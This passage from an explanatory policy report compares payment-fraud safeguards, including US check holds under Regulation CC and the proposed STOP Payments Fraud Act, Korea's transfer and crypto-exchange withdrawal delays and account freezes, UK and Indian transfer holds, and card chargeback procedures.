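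The American rule raises a different problem because it depends on age. It protects a firm that stops a lucid 66-year-old's withdrawal but not one that stops a healthy 29-year-old's. CNA interviewed a man of that age who had sent his life savings, about S$165,000, to an investment scam over two months. He said he would have been "super grateful" for a pause. Nearly two-thirds of Singapore's scam victims are under 50, though victims aged 65 and over lose the most on average. Interventions based on unusual behavior, which Law favors, would cover both groups and avoid treating older people as less capable.

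Public opinion seems to favor some interference. In the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), 83 percent of British adults said they would accept slight delays if the delays kept their payments secure. But the question presented the benefit as certain, and it did not cover whether a bank should be able to refuse a payment the customer had confirmed.

A bank can avoid some of the conflict if the customer agrees to its interference before any scammer calls, for example by naming a trusted contact. Singapore's banks also offer Money Lock, which lets customers set aside savings that can't be transferred digitally. By June 30, 2026, about 589,000 people had locked close to S$49 billion, an average of roughly S$83,000 per person. When a bank later refuses to transfer that money, it is enforcing the customer's own decision. A scammer can still persuade the customer to unlock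 the money, so the protection depends on how well the bank checks before unlocking it.

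## Holding deposited checks under United States law

American check holds make the payee wait for the money, whereas British banks hold suspicious transfers before the money leaves the payer's account. Congress limited check holds in 1987 because banks were keeping customers' money too long. A bill now before the House of Representatives would let banks hold suspicious deposits longer.

### Why Congress set deadlines

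The payee's bank has a good reason to hold a check, because it does not yet know whether the payer's bank will pay. Before 1987, it also had an incentive to prolong the hold, because it could earn interest on the money after the payer's bank had paid and before the customer had access to it. The Expedited Funds Availability Act set maximum holds. *Responding to Counterfeit Instrument Scams and Mail-Related Check Fraud* (Benton, 2025), an article by a specialist at the Philadelphia Fed, quotes a Senate report that said the Act was meant to "end excessive holds on customer deposits".

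The Act gives banks only one business day to release the money from payments that Congress considered safe, including Treasury checks, postal money orders and cashier's checks. A bank draws a cashier's check on itself, so the check cannot bounce for lack of money in a customer's account. A convincing forgery took expensive equipment in 1987, but according to Benton, cheap software and printers can now produce one that looks identical to a real check.

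Banks also collect checks faster than they used to, which is an argument for shorter holds. After a 2003 law, Check 21, made it easier to exchange images instead of paper, House Democrats urged the Federal Reserve to shorten the deadlines so that customers would benefit too. The industry answered that too few banks had adopted the technology, and the Fed declined to propose a change, according to American Banker's *Fed Won't Float New Check Hold Limits*.

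The rules still give banks five business days to release the funds from a check drawn in another of the Fed's check-processing regions. But the Fed merged those regions into one in 2010, so the two-day deadline for local checks now covers nearly every ordinary check.

### From deposit to release

The Fed's Regulation CC sets out the procedure banks follow under the Act. eCFR's *Availability of Funds and Collection of Checks (Regulation CC)* (1988) contains the current text, including the dollar amounts in force since July 1, 2025. A bank classifies the deposit, counts business days to find the deadline for releasing the money, and checks whether an exception allows a longer hold. If it uses an exception, it notifies the customer and releases the money by the new deadline.

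If a customer hands cash, a cashier's check or a postal money order to an employee, the bank must make the money available by the next business day. If she deposits it at the bank's own cash machine, the deadline is the second business day. Treasury checks deposited either way must be available by the next business day, as must incoming electronic payments. For most other checks, the bank must release the first $275 by the next business day and the rest by the second. It has five business days for deposits at another bank's machine.

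For ordinary checks, the bank may add one more day before the customer can withdraw the money in cash or send it electronically. It must still let her withdraw or send $550 by 5 p.m. on the second day. For example, a customer who deposits a $2,000 paycheck on Monday can use $275 on Tuesday. On Wednesday, the other $1,725 can cover checks she has written, but she can withdraw or send only $550 of it. She can withdraw or send the remaining $1,175 on Thursday.

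The regulation then lists exceptions, which let a bank keep the money longer. The main ones are in the table.

| Exception | When it applies | What the bank may do |
|---|---|---|
| New account | The account is less than 30 days old, and the customer is new to the bank | Hold ordinary checks with no federal deadline. For cashier's and government checks, hold the part above $6,725 for up to nine business days |
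| Large deposit | The customer deposits more than $6,725 in checks in one day | Hold the part above $6,725 longer |
| Redeposited check | The check has already come back unpaid | Hold it longer |
| Repeated overdrafts | The account was overdrawn on six days in six months, or on two days by at least $6,725 | Hold all checks longer until six months after the last overdraft |
| Reasonable cause | The bank has facts suggesting that the payer's bank will not pay | Hold that check longer |

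Apart from the new-account rule, the regulation lets the bank extend its deadline by a "reasonable period". For most checks this is up to five more business days. IOFM's *The Potential Impact of Proposed Payments Fraud Legislation on Vendor Check Payments* gives the same figure for large deposits. A bank may hold a check longer, but Benton notes that it then has the burden of justifying the delay. If a customer deposits a $10,000 check on Monday, the bank must release $6,725 by Wednesday and can hold the other $3,275 until the following Wednesday.

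The large-deposit exception covers more deposits than it once did because its threshold stayed at $5,000 until July 2020 while prices more than doubled. This let banks hold more and more ordinary deposits without suspecting anything. The Fed and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now adjust the threshold for inflation every five years.

Only the reasonable-cause exception requires the bank to judge the particular check. The bank needs facts that would give a reasonable person a "well-grounded belief" that the check is uncollectible, and it cannot base that belief on the type of check or customer. A bank that has seen many counterfeit cashier's checks therefore cannot use this exception to hold every cashier's check. It needs evidence about the particular check, such as a misspelled bank name or confirmation from the supposed issuer that the check is not genuine.

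The bank must tell the customer in writing why it is holding the check and when she will have the money. If she deposits the check with an employee who already knows the reason for the hold, she must get the notice then. Otherwise the bank has until the next business day after the deposit or after it learns the reason, whichever is later. A customer notified after the deposit may already have written checks against it. If the bank gave her no written notice when she made the deposit and the check turns out to be good, it generally cannot keep overdraft fees that the hold caused. She can also sue over an unlawful hold for her actual losses plus $125 to $1,350, though few people would hire a lawyer for that amount.

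### A counterfeit cashier's check, day by day

In one scam that Benton describes, a criminal offers to pay someone for carrying an advertisement on her car. In the example below, the victim has $300 in her account when a counterfeit cashier's check for $5,000 arrives. The criminal tells her to keep $600 and wire $4,400 to the company that will apply the advertisement.

| Day | The customer | The check |
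|---|---|---|
| Monday | She hands the check to a cashier at her bank. | Her bank sends an image to the bank named on the check. |
| Tuesday | The full $5,000 is available. She wires $4,400, which leaves her $900. | The image reaches the named bank. |
| Wednesday | She spends $350, which leaves her $550. | The named bank finds that it never issued the check and returns it unpaid. |
| Thursday | Her bank takes back the $5,000. She now owes it $4,450, plus any fees. | The unpaid check reaches her bank. |

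Even with this quick return, the scammer has had the wired money for two days. A counterfeit can take longer to come back if its routing number belongs to a different bank from the one named on the check, because the image may go to the wrong place first.

The customer has good reason to think the check has cleared. Under Regulation CC, she can use "available" money in every way her bank would normally let her use "actually and finally collected funds". Her balance looks the same as it would if the other bank had paid, and the wire goes through. She sees no sign that her bank has in effect lent her the $5,000. Benton adds that many people believe a cashier's check cannot fail, so they take next-day availability as proof that the bank has its money.

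She bears the loss because her bank can reverse the deposit but usually cannot recover the wire. If she cannot repay the $4,450, the bank loses it instead. She may well blame the bank for telling her the money was there, although federal law required the bank to make it available.

A cashier's check suits the scammer because people trust it and because banks have the shortest deadline for making its funds available. He also avoids the large-deposit exception by keeping the amount below $6,725. The new-account rule would not help his victim even if she had opened her account two weeks earlier, because it leaves the first $6,725 of a cashier's check on the normal schedule.

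If the same check had been subject to the schedule for ordinary checks, she could have wired only $825 of it by Wednesday evening. The remaining $4,175 would not have been available to wire until Thursday, the day the check came back. The slower schedule would therefore save most of the money when a counterfeit check is returned this quickly, but not when the return takes a week.

Banks can also look for the scam when the customer sends the money on. Benton suggests training wire staff to notice a customer who rarely sends wires but wants to send one soon after depositing a cashier's check, especially if the recipient is abroad. Questioning these customers would inconvenience far fewer people than holding every cashier's check longer, because most depositors do not wire the money to a stranger the next day.

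Stolen checks exploit the same gap, but here the depositor is the thief or the thief's mule. Criminals take checks from mailboxes, wash off the ink, write in a new payee and amount, and try to withdraw the money before the person who wrote the check notices. Holding the deposit for an extra week may not be enough if that person first sees the altered check on a monthly statement. Many banks offer businesses a faster safeguard called positive pay, in which the business sends its bank a list of the checks it has written and the bank asks about any check presented for payment that does not match the list.

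### What longer holds would save and cost

Criminals stole more than $1.3 billion through check fraud in 2023 and 2024, according to Rep. Young Kim's office (2026), which published the figure in support of her bill to allow longer holds. Benton cites federal data showing that financial institutions sent the US Treasury 15,417 reports of check fraud linked to stolen mail in six months of 2023. Those reports covered more than $688 million in transactions, or about $45,000 a report. Benton also cites federal data showing that reports of suspected check fraud of all kinds nearly doubled between 2021 and 2023.

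These figures show that the problem is large, but not how much of it a longer hold would prevent. The $688 million is the value of suspicious transactions, not the amount lost. The totals also include checks that banks could have held under existing exceptions, and thefts that the payer discovered too late for any reasonable hold to help.

Fraud is rare among checks too. The FTC received 13,616 complaints about fake-check scams in 2024, while the Fed processed nearly 3 billion commercial checks. That is about one complaint for every 220,000 checks. Many victims do not complain, and thefts from the mail are a separate problem. But even if the true number of fakes were a hundred times higher, holding every check longer would delay more than 2,000 legitimate checks for each fake caught.

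The harm from those delays is harder to measure. Banks must keep records of exception holds but do not have to publish how many they place or how many of the held checks turn out to be good. Without these figures, nobody can say how common excessive holds still are, or whether poorer customers face more of them. Regulators could learn a good deal by collecting the banks' records.

The regulation's terms suggest that longer holds most affect customers without savings to draw on while they wait. A worker who deposits a $1,200 paycheck on Friday would normally have all of it by Tuesday. If her bank uses an exception, it can hold the whole amount, including the first $275, until the Tuesday after that, 11 days after the deposit. If she lives from one paycheck to the next, she may miss the rent. The repeated-overdraft exception is aimed at customers like her. If their accounts are overdrawn on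 six days in six months, the bank can place a longer hold on every check they deposit, even if all of their earlier checks were good.

Fraud is also particularly harsh for poor families because they have fewer resources to help them recover, as the National Consumer Law Center (2025), which represents low-income consumers, told Congress. For the woman with $300, an unnecessary hold could mean a late fee, but the counterfeit check left her owing more than $4,000.

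Suppose a week's delay would cost an honest depositor $100, a review would cost the bank $35, and holding her check would save the full $4,400. Under the rule for when a hold is worthwhile, the bank should then hold the check if the chance of fraud is above 3 percent ($135 divided by $4,500). That is far below what most people would call a well-grounded belief, so the present standard probably makes banks release some checks they should hold for a few days. Banks should not necessarily hold every cashier's check, though, since nothing suggests that 3 percent of them are fake. The cost to honest customers also rises with time, and $100 would be far too low for a tenant who loses her home after six weeks without the money.

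### The STOP Payments Fraud Act

Kim, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9331, the *Strengthening Transaction Oversight and Preventing Payments Fraud Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on June 18, 2026. The bill's original text would let a bank hold a check on "reasonable suspicion" that it is false, unauthorized or otherwise involves fraud. The bank would need indicators that could lead a reasonable person to suspect fraud, and it would have to give those reasons in its notice to the customer.

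This lowers the standard of proof and changes what the bank has to suspect. Today, a hold depends on whether the payer's bank will pay the check. An altered check drawn on a full account may well be paid at first, so a bank can strongly suspect theft without having reason to think the check is uncollectible. A software alert that is right one time in six would probably not justify a hold under the present rule, but might under the new one.

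The bill's original text set no limit on the length of such a hold and left that decision to the Fed and the CFPB. Gorshein, Nionakis and colleagues (2026) therefore called the holds "uncapped" in *Proposed House Bill Aims to Expand Holds for Suspected Fraudulent Checks*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. The House Financial Services Committee has since amended the bill. According to a summary by Legilist (2026), a legislation-tracking service, the limit is now 10 days for an initial hold and 45 days for an extended one. If the extended hold starts when the initial one ends, an honest depositor could wait 55 days.

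Britain's limit is four business days. American banks have some reason to want longer, because a check can come back unpaid after that. But 45 days is long enough for a depositor to miss two rent payments. Britain also lets a bank use the time only to make enquiries. The original bill had no such rule, so a bank could have left a check untouched until the deadline.

A separate provision would let banks treat an established account like a new one for up to 60 days in circumstances that the Fed and the CFPB identify as associated with greater fraud risk. The new-account rules set no federal deadline for releasing funds from ordinary checks, so the bank could hold a paycheck it had no reason to doubt. The 60-day limit applies to "each such occurrence", so a customer who triggered the rule repeatedly could face a series of 60-day periods. The provision's effect would depend heavily on which circumstances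 the regulators choose. A sudden change of address and phone number before a large deposit might justify extra care, but a low balance would not.

The bill would also extend fraud holds to incoming wires. Banks currently must make a wire available by the business day after they receive final payment, and the exceptions for suspicious checks do not apply. Because the wired money has already arrived, the bank's suspicion would concern how the payer came to send it. The bill bars banks from basing this suspicion on a class of wires or people. It does not mention the batch transfers through which most employers pay wages, so direct deposits would keep their present deadline.

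The original bill would have ended next-day availability for Treasury and cashier's checks. The amended bill instead requires the Fed and the CFPB to decide whether losses from fraud justify the change. This is better because the two kinds of check carry different risks. A bank can verify a Treasury check on a government website, which makes a delay harder to justify. The federal government has also stopped issuing most paper checks, and its exceptions include emergency payments to people who would suffer hardship if paid electronically, so a slower schedule could delay money for people who urgently need it.

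Under the American bill, a bank that holds a wire without giving written notice at the time could not charge for an overdraft that the hold caused. A bank that gives notice could still charge the fee, even if the wire proves to be genuine. The bill would therefore encourage banks to send prompt notices but give them little reason to avoid unnecessary holds. Britain makes the bank cover such charges whether or not it gave notice.

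Holding a good check mostly hurts the depositor, while the bank may bear the loss from releasing a bad one. British banks have a similar incentive to hold payments, but their duty to reimburse victims at least protects customers when a hold fails to stop fraud. In the United States, a July 2026 report by House Republicans endorsed H.R. 9331, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). *GOP fraud plan* (Pape, 2026) reports that they supported making deposited funds available more slowly but declined to make banks bear the losses from authorized scams.

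Banks of every size support the bill. ICBA's *Letter in Support of the STOP Payments Fraud Act (H.R. 9331)* (2026), from the community banks' trade group, argues that extended holds would give banks time to investigate. America's Credit Unions' *Anti-fraud bills set for House Financial Services markup today* makes a similar case for credit unions. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, had asked regulators to expand holds on checks and allow them for suspicious electronic payments in general, which would go further than the bill's provision on wires.

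Consumer groups have said less about H.R. 9331. The day before the committee voted, the National Consumer Law Center (2026) named four bills on the agenda that it said would harm struggling families, and H.R. 9331 was not one of them. The center may have left it out only because it considered the others worse. Gorshein and colleagues expect consumer groups to press for strict limits when regulators write the detailed rules.

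The committee approved the amended bill 51 to 0 on June 30, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy (2026). By contrast, two other bills that the bankers' association supported passed that day by 27 to 23 and 28 to 23, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House committee advances ABA-backed bills on fair credit liability, check fraud* (2026). The committee filed its report on September 1, which put H.R. 9331 on the House calendar. This made the bill eligible for a vote but did not schedule one, and FastDemocracy lists no later action.

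If the bill became law, regulators would have a year to write the rules, which would take effect 60 days later, so banks might have to wait about 14 months for the new powers. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

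## Holding money in the receiving account

The payee's bank can hold an incoming transfer, just as it can hold a check, even if the payer is still on the phone with the scammer and assuring her own bank that nothing is wrong. But the account holder may be innocent, such as someone who sold a sofa and doesn't know the buyer paid with stolen money.

The receiving bank credits the money to the account, then becomes suspicious because of a victim's call, a warning from the sending bank or activity in the account. It blocks withdrawals of that sum or the whole balance, and traces where the money came from and whether any of it has been sent elsewhere. It then returns the money to the victim or releases it to the account holder.

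South Korea has written a version of this procedure into law. DAXA (2026), an alliance of the country's crypto exchanges, lists the stages as the victim's claim, the freeze, the account holder's objection, the end of the holder's right to the money, and the refund. The holder's right has to end before the refund because a bank owes the balance to its account holder, no matter who sent the money. The victim does not have to sue, according to *Crypto Voice Phishing Recovery in Korea* (2026), by the law firm Cha & Kwon.

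A bank that waits for a victim's report will often freeze an empty account, because mules pass the money on quickly. Korea has therefore also used fixed delays, which restrict a deposit before anyone suspects fraud.

### Korea's cash-machine delay

Since June 26, 2012, Koreans who receive a large transfer have had to wait before withdrawing it at a cash machine. At first, the rule imposed a 10-minute delay on transfers of 3 million won (then about $2,570) or more, according to ATM Marketplace's *S Korea makes a move to foil phishing scams* (2012). An official at the Financial Supervisory Service (FSS), which supervises Korean banks, said most victims realized they had been defrauded immediately after sending the money, but in about 75 percent of cases the thieves had taken it within 10 minutes. The delay left time for the victim to report the fraud and for the bank to freeze the account.

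The threshold was crude, but it covered about 84 percent of the transfers that scammers asked for and fewer than 10 percent of honest transfers, because only those were for at least 3 million won. The hold also rarely inconvenienced honest payees, since few people need to withdraw a large transfer within 10 minutes of receiving it.

A scammer could avoid the wait by asking for two transfers of 2.9 million won. Banks later lowered the threshold to 1 million won, which makes splitting a payment more work, and lengthened the delay to 30 minutes. According to Hana Bank's customer guide, *보이스피싱 사기 예방 제도 및 서비스*, the delay now covers transfers made at a cash machine as well as withdrawals. The delay applies only to the deposited amount, so the account holder can still use the rest of her balance. Customers at a branch counter do not have to wait.

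Losses to voice phishing, in which callers pose as police, bank staff or relatives, fell from about 102 billion won in 2011 to 60 billion in 2012 and 55 billion in 2013. The delay may have contributed, but it was in force for only half of 2012, and annual totals don't distinguish its effect from that of other changes. Any benefit did not last, as losses had reached 774.4 billion won by 2021, according to *Financial Measures to Stamp Out Vishing Scams* (2022) from the Financial Services Commission, which sets Korea's financial policy. A delay at cash machines does little to stop a thief who can move the money online.

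### Three exchanges drop their withdrawal delays

Crypto exchanges gave thieves such a route. 채 (2026) reports the FSC's account of the method in *거래소 출금 지연 뚫렸다…사기계좌 59%가 예외, 송금했다면 은행·거래소·경찰 동시 신고*. The scammer persuades the victim to send money from her bank to an account linked to an exchange. The scammer uses the money to buy crypto, then sends the crypto to another wallet or a foreign firm, where it becomes hard to trace.

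Since 2019, Korean exchanges had voluntarily barred new customers from moving crypto to an outside wallet until 72 hours after depositing won. In the second half of 2024, three exchanges suspended the delay, citing the inconvenience to customers. Asia Business Daily's *To Prevent Voice Phishing Abuse, Bithumb and Other Exchanges Resume Withdrawal Delay* gives the FSS's figures on how often banks then froze accounts linked to each exchange because of voice phishing.

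| Exchange | Suspended the delay | Freezes before | Freezes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbit | July 2024 | 0 | 29 |
| Bithumb | September 2024 | 13 a month | 402 a month |
| Coinone | October 2024 | 3 | 83 |

The Bithumb figures are monthly averages, and the others probably are too. The first Bithumb figure covers the six months before the change. The amount frozen at Bithumb rose even faster than the number of cases, from 26 million won a month to about 1 billion.

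Three firms removed the same safeguard in different months, and freezes rose at each. This is close to a natural experiment, a comparison created by events outside a researcher's control. Asia Business Daily (2025) reports that Nonghyup Bank, then Bithumb's partner, also traced an increase in its freezes to September 2024 and blamed the end of Bithumb's delay.

Other changes could have raised the numbers, but probably not by this much. Voice-phishing losses rose 98 percent in the first half of 2025, according to Financial News' *Damage in the First Half Alone Reaches 640 Billion* (2025). Banks had also begun to freeze accounts over more kinds of fraud, including investment scams. But while freezes at Bithumb had risen 31-fold, requests for freezes at eight large Korean banks rose only 15 percent in 2024, and their monthly rate in early 2025 was 56 percent above the 2024 average.

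The number of thefts the delay had prevented is harder to estimate. A scammer who can choose among exchanges will prefer one that lets him withdraw the money immediately. Some of the money that went through Bithumb might otherwise have gone through a foreign exchange or an ordinary mule account, and the victims would have lost it anyway. Comparable figures from exchanges that kept the delay would help, because a fall in fraud there at the same time would suggest that criminals had merely moved to Bithumb. Without those figures, the episode is strong evidence that a delay drives scammers away from an exchange, but it doesn't show much about whether they steal less in total.

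### The exemptions

On May 8, 2025, the FSS announced that all three exchanges would bring back the delay that month. According to DAXA (2025), a common standard followed on June 24 at every exchange that accepts won. Customers cannot withdraw any crypto for 72 hours after their first deposit. They cannot withdraw crypto worth the amount deposited for 24 hours after each later deposit.

A criminal can avoid the longer wait by making a small first deposit three days before he calls his victim, so that only the 24-hour delay applies to her money. Victims of such scams can also take several days to report the theft, so either period may end before they do.

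The exemptions were a bigger weakness. Each exchange decided which customers could skip the delay. One looked at the number of trading days and the customer's history with the exchange, another at the number of deposits and withdrawals, and a third at the amount traded and any past financial incidents. A criminal could meet some of these conditions by keeping an account open and making a few trades.

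From June to September 2025, the FSC counted 2,526 exchange accounts that criminals had used for fraud. Of these accounts, 59 percent (1,490) were exempt, which is the figure in the headline of the report by 채. The exempt accounts were linked to 170.5 billion of the 225.7 billion won lost, or 75.5 percent. That is about 114 million won for each exempt account and 53 million for each of the others.

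These figures show that the delay did not apply to most of the stolen money. They do not prove that criminals sought out exemptions, because we would also need to know how many honest customers had them. If 59 percent of all accounts were exempt, criminals would have been no more likely than anyone else to have an exempt account. The larger losses are consistent with criminals using exempt accounts for their biggest thefts, but active traders also generally move larger sums.

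The figures also do not measure how well the delay worked on the other 1,036 accounts. The FSC would need to publish how much of those accounts' 55.2 billion won was still there when the exchange or bank stepped in. The earlier freeze figures cannot replace this data because they evidently measure something different. The average freeze linked to Bithumb involved about 2.5 million won, while the average fraudulent account in the later count involved 89 million. The reinstatement is therefore not a clean test of whether the harm fell once the delay returned.

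Uniform rules for exemptions took effect in April 2026. Exchanges must now consider how often and how long a customer has traded and how much she has deposited and withdrawn. The rules also list conditions that disqualify her. In a simulation using customers at the end of 2025, the rules reduced the number of exempt customers to 1 percent or less of its previous level. Exempt customers must undergo stricter identity checks at least once a year, including questions about the source of their money. Exchanges can still make an exception for an honest customer who urgently needs to withdraw, for example to avoid a forced sale of her investments.

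Losses to voice phishing have since fallen sharply, but the fall began before the new rules. Money Today (2026) reports losses of 632.4 billion won from October 2025 to July 2026, down 43.2 percent from the same months a year earlier. Losses fell in every month, including the six before April. The government attributes the decline to a shift toward using AI and telecommunications technology to block scams early. Losses in July were 74.9 percent lower than a year before, and the tighter exemptions may have helped, but national totals don't separate their effect from that of other causes.

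Japan is now adopting a similar delay. In August 2026, its financial regulator, the FSA, asked all crypto exchanges to restrict withdrawals for a period after a customer deposits money or buys crypto (*暗号資産を用いた詐欺被害等防止に向けた対策の一層の強化について（要請）*, 2026). Each exchange can decide how to do this and how strictly, which risks repeating Korea's experience with uneven exemptions. The request also responds to investment and romance scams, in which victims may open the exchange account themselves and send the crypto to the scammer. In those cases, the delay applies to the payer and has the same limits as India's proposed one-hour lag.

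### Returning money that has become crypto

Until October 2026, Korea's refund procedure for scam victims covered only money, so freezing a scammer's crypto did not guarantee that the victim could get it back. An amendment passed in March extended the procedure to crypto and gave exchanges much the same duties as banks. Exchanges must check the purpose of transactions, watch for signs of voice phishing, freeze suspicious accounts and help refund victims, according to FSC's *Revised Rules on Telecom-based Financial Fraud to Bolster Response against Vishing Scams* (2026).

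They must also join a system through which banks, telecommunications firms and investigators share warnings. A separate law, described in FSC's *Legislative Ground Established to More Effectively Prevent Suspicious Transactions* (2026), created the category of "fraud-linked suspicious account" to allow this sharing. Shared warnings could help an exchange act on a bank's suspicion before the crypto leaves the account.

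Crypto complicates refunds because its price can change while an account is frozen. If a victim sends 10 million won and the scammer converts it into bitcoin, the account may be worth 8 million or 12 million won by the time she receives her refund. FSC's *Rules Change Proposed to Enable Loss Refund from Voice Phishing Scams* (2026) proposes returning whatever asset was in the account at the time of the freeze, so she would receive bitcoin and bear any fall in its price during the procedure. If an account holds a mixture of assets to be refunded, the draft rules would value stolen crypto at its market price when the freeze began.

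Many victims have never owned crypto and would not know what to do with it. The draft lets designated firms sell the crypto and pay victims in won. This makes the refund usable, but the price risk remains because the firms sell after the freeze.

### Incoming transfers in Britain, India and the United States

British banks have no equivalent of Korea's fixed delay. The law normally requires the payee's bank to make money available as soon as it arrives, and the 2024 extension applies only to outgoing payments. According to the FCA, a bank can delay an incoming payment without being liable if releasing the money might breach the laws against money laundering or terrorist financing, or if the bank's responsible officer cannot tell whether it would, for reasons outside the bank's control.

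The second situation gives a bank time to ask the payee, the payer's bank or the police for information. The FCA sets no limit in days, but it expects the bank to work as quickly as practicable and to release the money once it finds no legal obstacle. The FCA's draft guidance called the conditions a "high threshold", but the FCA later dropped the phrase because some firms thought it was introducing a new test.

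An honest payee may have less protection than an honest payer. The bank should date the deposit from when the money arrived, so that the payee doesn't lose any interest, but the guidance doesn't provide compensation for late fees as it does for outgoing holds. The bank should also explain the delay unless that would be illegal. If an explanation could tip off a suspect, an innocent seller might learn only that her money is unavailable. One respondent asked the FCA to clarify how delays at both ends of a payment could add up, but others thought banks were unlikely to combine them, and the FCA left its guidance unchanged.

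The Reserve Bank of India proposed a limit that would apply even without suspicion of fraud. An individual's or small firm's account could receive up to ₹2.5 million (about $25,000) a year, or less if the customer's bank chose, unless that bank had seen evidence, such as income, business revenue or family wealth, that the customer needed more. Anything above the limit would appear as a "shadow credit", which the customer could see but not spend. If the customer could not satisfy the bank within 30 days, the bank would return the money to its source.

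The proposal made large mule accounts less useful, but a criminal could still receive up to ₹2.5 million in each account. At that limit, about 92,000 mule accounts could have received all the money from digital payment fraud reported in India in 2025. An honest engineer earning ₹220,000 a month would reach the limit with her twelfth salary of the year and have to send documents to get that payment.

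Returning money to its source can also send it back to the criminal. If stolen money passes through one mule account before reaching the account with the limit, the source is that first mule account. A bank therefore has to trace the payment to the victim before returning it. The Reserve Bank dropped the limit from its November draft.

In the United States, Nacha writes the rules for the batch transfers that carry most wages. Since October 2024, these rules have let a receiving bank miss Nacha's deadline for releasing a transfer if it reasonably suspects that someone tricked the payer into sending it. But Regulation CC still requires the bank to release the money by the next business day. The exception gives the bank roughly one extra day, which is enough to call the payer's bank but probably not to resolve a disputed case.

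### Freezes that criminals cause on purpose

Some Korean criminals profit from freezes by arranging for scam money to reach a stranger's account, waiting for the bank to freeze the account, and demanding payment to get the freeze lifted. The stranger cannot pay her rent or withdraw her wages, and may pay the criminal even if he has no power over the bank's decision. Asia Business Daily's *Account Frozen by Voice Phishing?* reports that this "account blackmail" has locked people out of their accounts for months.

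A bank cannot unfreeze the account of everyone who claims to be innocent, because money mules make the same claim. Some account holders fall between accomplice and bystander. KB Kookmin Bank told Asia Business Daily that men in their twenties and thirties often pass on scam money after accepting what looks like a part-time job making transfers. Others do so because they have been told that frequent transactions will help them get a cheap loan. The bank therefore has to judge what the account holder knew as well as where the money came from.

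Banks previously had no deadline for deciding on an account holder's objection. The FSS now gives them, in principle, five business days once the account holder has supplied enough evidence. They can take five more if they need further documents and another three if those are incomplete, for a maximum of 13 business days. The FSS has also standardized the documents that banks may ask for at the start.

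A case qualifies for a faster review only if the deposit is small, the account has no earlier freezes, and its other transactions clearly relate to living expenses. The bank must then promptly release everything except the disputed deposit. This removes most of the criminal's leverage. If he sends 200,000 won to a woman with 8 million in her account, she loses access only to the 200,000, which was never hers, and has no reason to pay him.

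Korea already limits other holds to the amount in question. The cash-machine delay covers only the deposit, and when stolen money enters an exchange's pooled bank account, the bank freezes only the amount of the loss. Applying the same limit to every personal account would be risky, though. A mule may have received money from five victims when only one has called the bank, and releasing the rest would let the mule withdraw the other four victims' money. An account with no earlier freezes and an ordinary pattern of spending is much less likely to contain money from other victims.

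The living-expenses condition could exclude the people criminals can target most easily. A small shop may publish its account number and receive transfers from strangers all day, so its records will not look like a household's. If its owner does not qualify for the faster review, she may have to run the business without the money in that account for up to 13 business days.

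## Reversing card payments through chargebacks

Card networks let a purchase go through without making the payer wait or freezing the payee's account, and then give the customer months to dispute it. If she does, her card's issuer and the shop's bank contest the money under rules they accepted when they joined the network. Few purchases are disputed, so most customers and shops never notice that the payment was reversible.

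### A disputed $400 purchase

Suppose a customer orders a $400 desk online with a Mastercard credit card on March 2, and the shop promises to deliver it by March 16. She says the desk never came, and the shop says the carrier left it at her door. She complains to her card's issuer, which deals with the shop through the shop's bank, called the acquirer.

Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023) describes how money moves during a chargeback. The table combines its deadlines with those in the *Mastercard Chargeback Guide 2026* (2025) from Chargeflow, which sells dispute services to merchants.

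| Stage | What happens | Deadline | Who has the $400 afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The issuer approves the payment, and the acquirer pays the shop. | None | The shop |
| Claim | The customer tells the issuer that the desk never came. | Early enough for the issuer to file a chargeback | The shop |
| Provisional credit | The issuer takes the $400 off her bill for now. | Depends on the law and the issuer | The shop; the issuer covers the customer's $400 |
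| Chargeback | Mastercard debits the acquirer and credits the issuer. The acquirer takes the money from the shop. | Usually 120 days after the expected delivery date | The customer |
| Merchant's evidence | The acquirer rejects the chargeback and sends the delivery record. Mastercard moves the money back. | 20 to 45 days for the acquirer, often less for the shop | The acquirer or the shop; the issuer again covers the customer |
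| Second round | The issuer explains why the evidence is not good enough. | 30 days for the acquirer to answer | No change, unless the acquirer gives in or fails to answer |
| Network ruling | Mastercard decides who pays. | 10 days for the acquirer to answer; 45 days for the loser to appeal | The winner |

Mastercard moves the money twice before it judges any evidence, first to the issuer when the issuer files a chargeback, then back to the acquirer when the acquirer sends the shop's response. This keeps costs low in the early stages, but it also means the shop can get its $400 back in May and lose it again in August.

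A ruling is expensive for a dispute of this size. Losing one can cost up to $600, according to the payment processor Adyen, which Chargeflow cites. A shop that gives in loses $400, while one that fights until a ruling and loses could lose up to $1,000. At that cost, continuing makes sense only if the shop thinks its chance of winning is above 60 percent. The issuer faces a similar choice, so most disputes over a desk ought to end before a ruling.

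The rules also try to stop anyone from being paid twice. Mastercard's rulebook, the *Chargeback Guide* (2023), allows the issuer to charge back each amount only once and bars customers and shops from keeping both the money and the goods. If the shop refunds the customer directly, the acquirer must report the refund when it sends its evidence. A shop that refunds her after that point may lose the $400 twice, because the acquirer can then only write to the issuer and ask for the money back.

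### The customer's rights in law

A chargeback is a claim by one bank against another, and only the customer's bank, the issuer, can file it. The customer's legal rights are against her own bank. If the law entitles her to a refund, the bank owes it even if it has missed the card network's deadline for filing a chargeback and cannot recover the money from the shop. The bank may also be able to get her money back through a chargeback when she has no legal right to a refund.

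Regulation Z, the main law for American credit cards, treats goods that never arrived as a billing error. The customer must describe the error in writing, and the bank must receive the letter within 60 days of sending the first bill that shows the error, according to the OCC's *What do I do if I dispute a charge on my credit card account?* The bank then has 30 days to acknowledge the letter. It must resolve the claim within two full billing cycles and in no more than 90 days, as CFPB (2020) explains. The customer does not have to pay the disputed amount in the meantime. The bank may also correct the bill without investigating, according to the CFPB's interpretation of the rule. For a small sum, this may cost the bank less than an investigation.

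The billing-error rules do not cover complaints about the quality of goods the customer accepted. If a desk arrives with a cracked top and the customer keeps it, she has to rely on a separate right to withhold payment from the bank when a shop breaks its contract. This right covers only what she still owes on the purchase and generally applies only to shops in her own state or within 100 miles of her home, so it is poorly suited to online shopping.

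Regulation E applies to debit card payments, which come straight from the buyer's bank account. It covers payments the buyer did not authorize and payments for the wrong amount, but not goods that failed to arrive. A buyer whose goods never arrive therefore depends on the card network's rules and the bank's willingness to use them.

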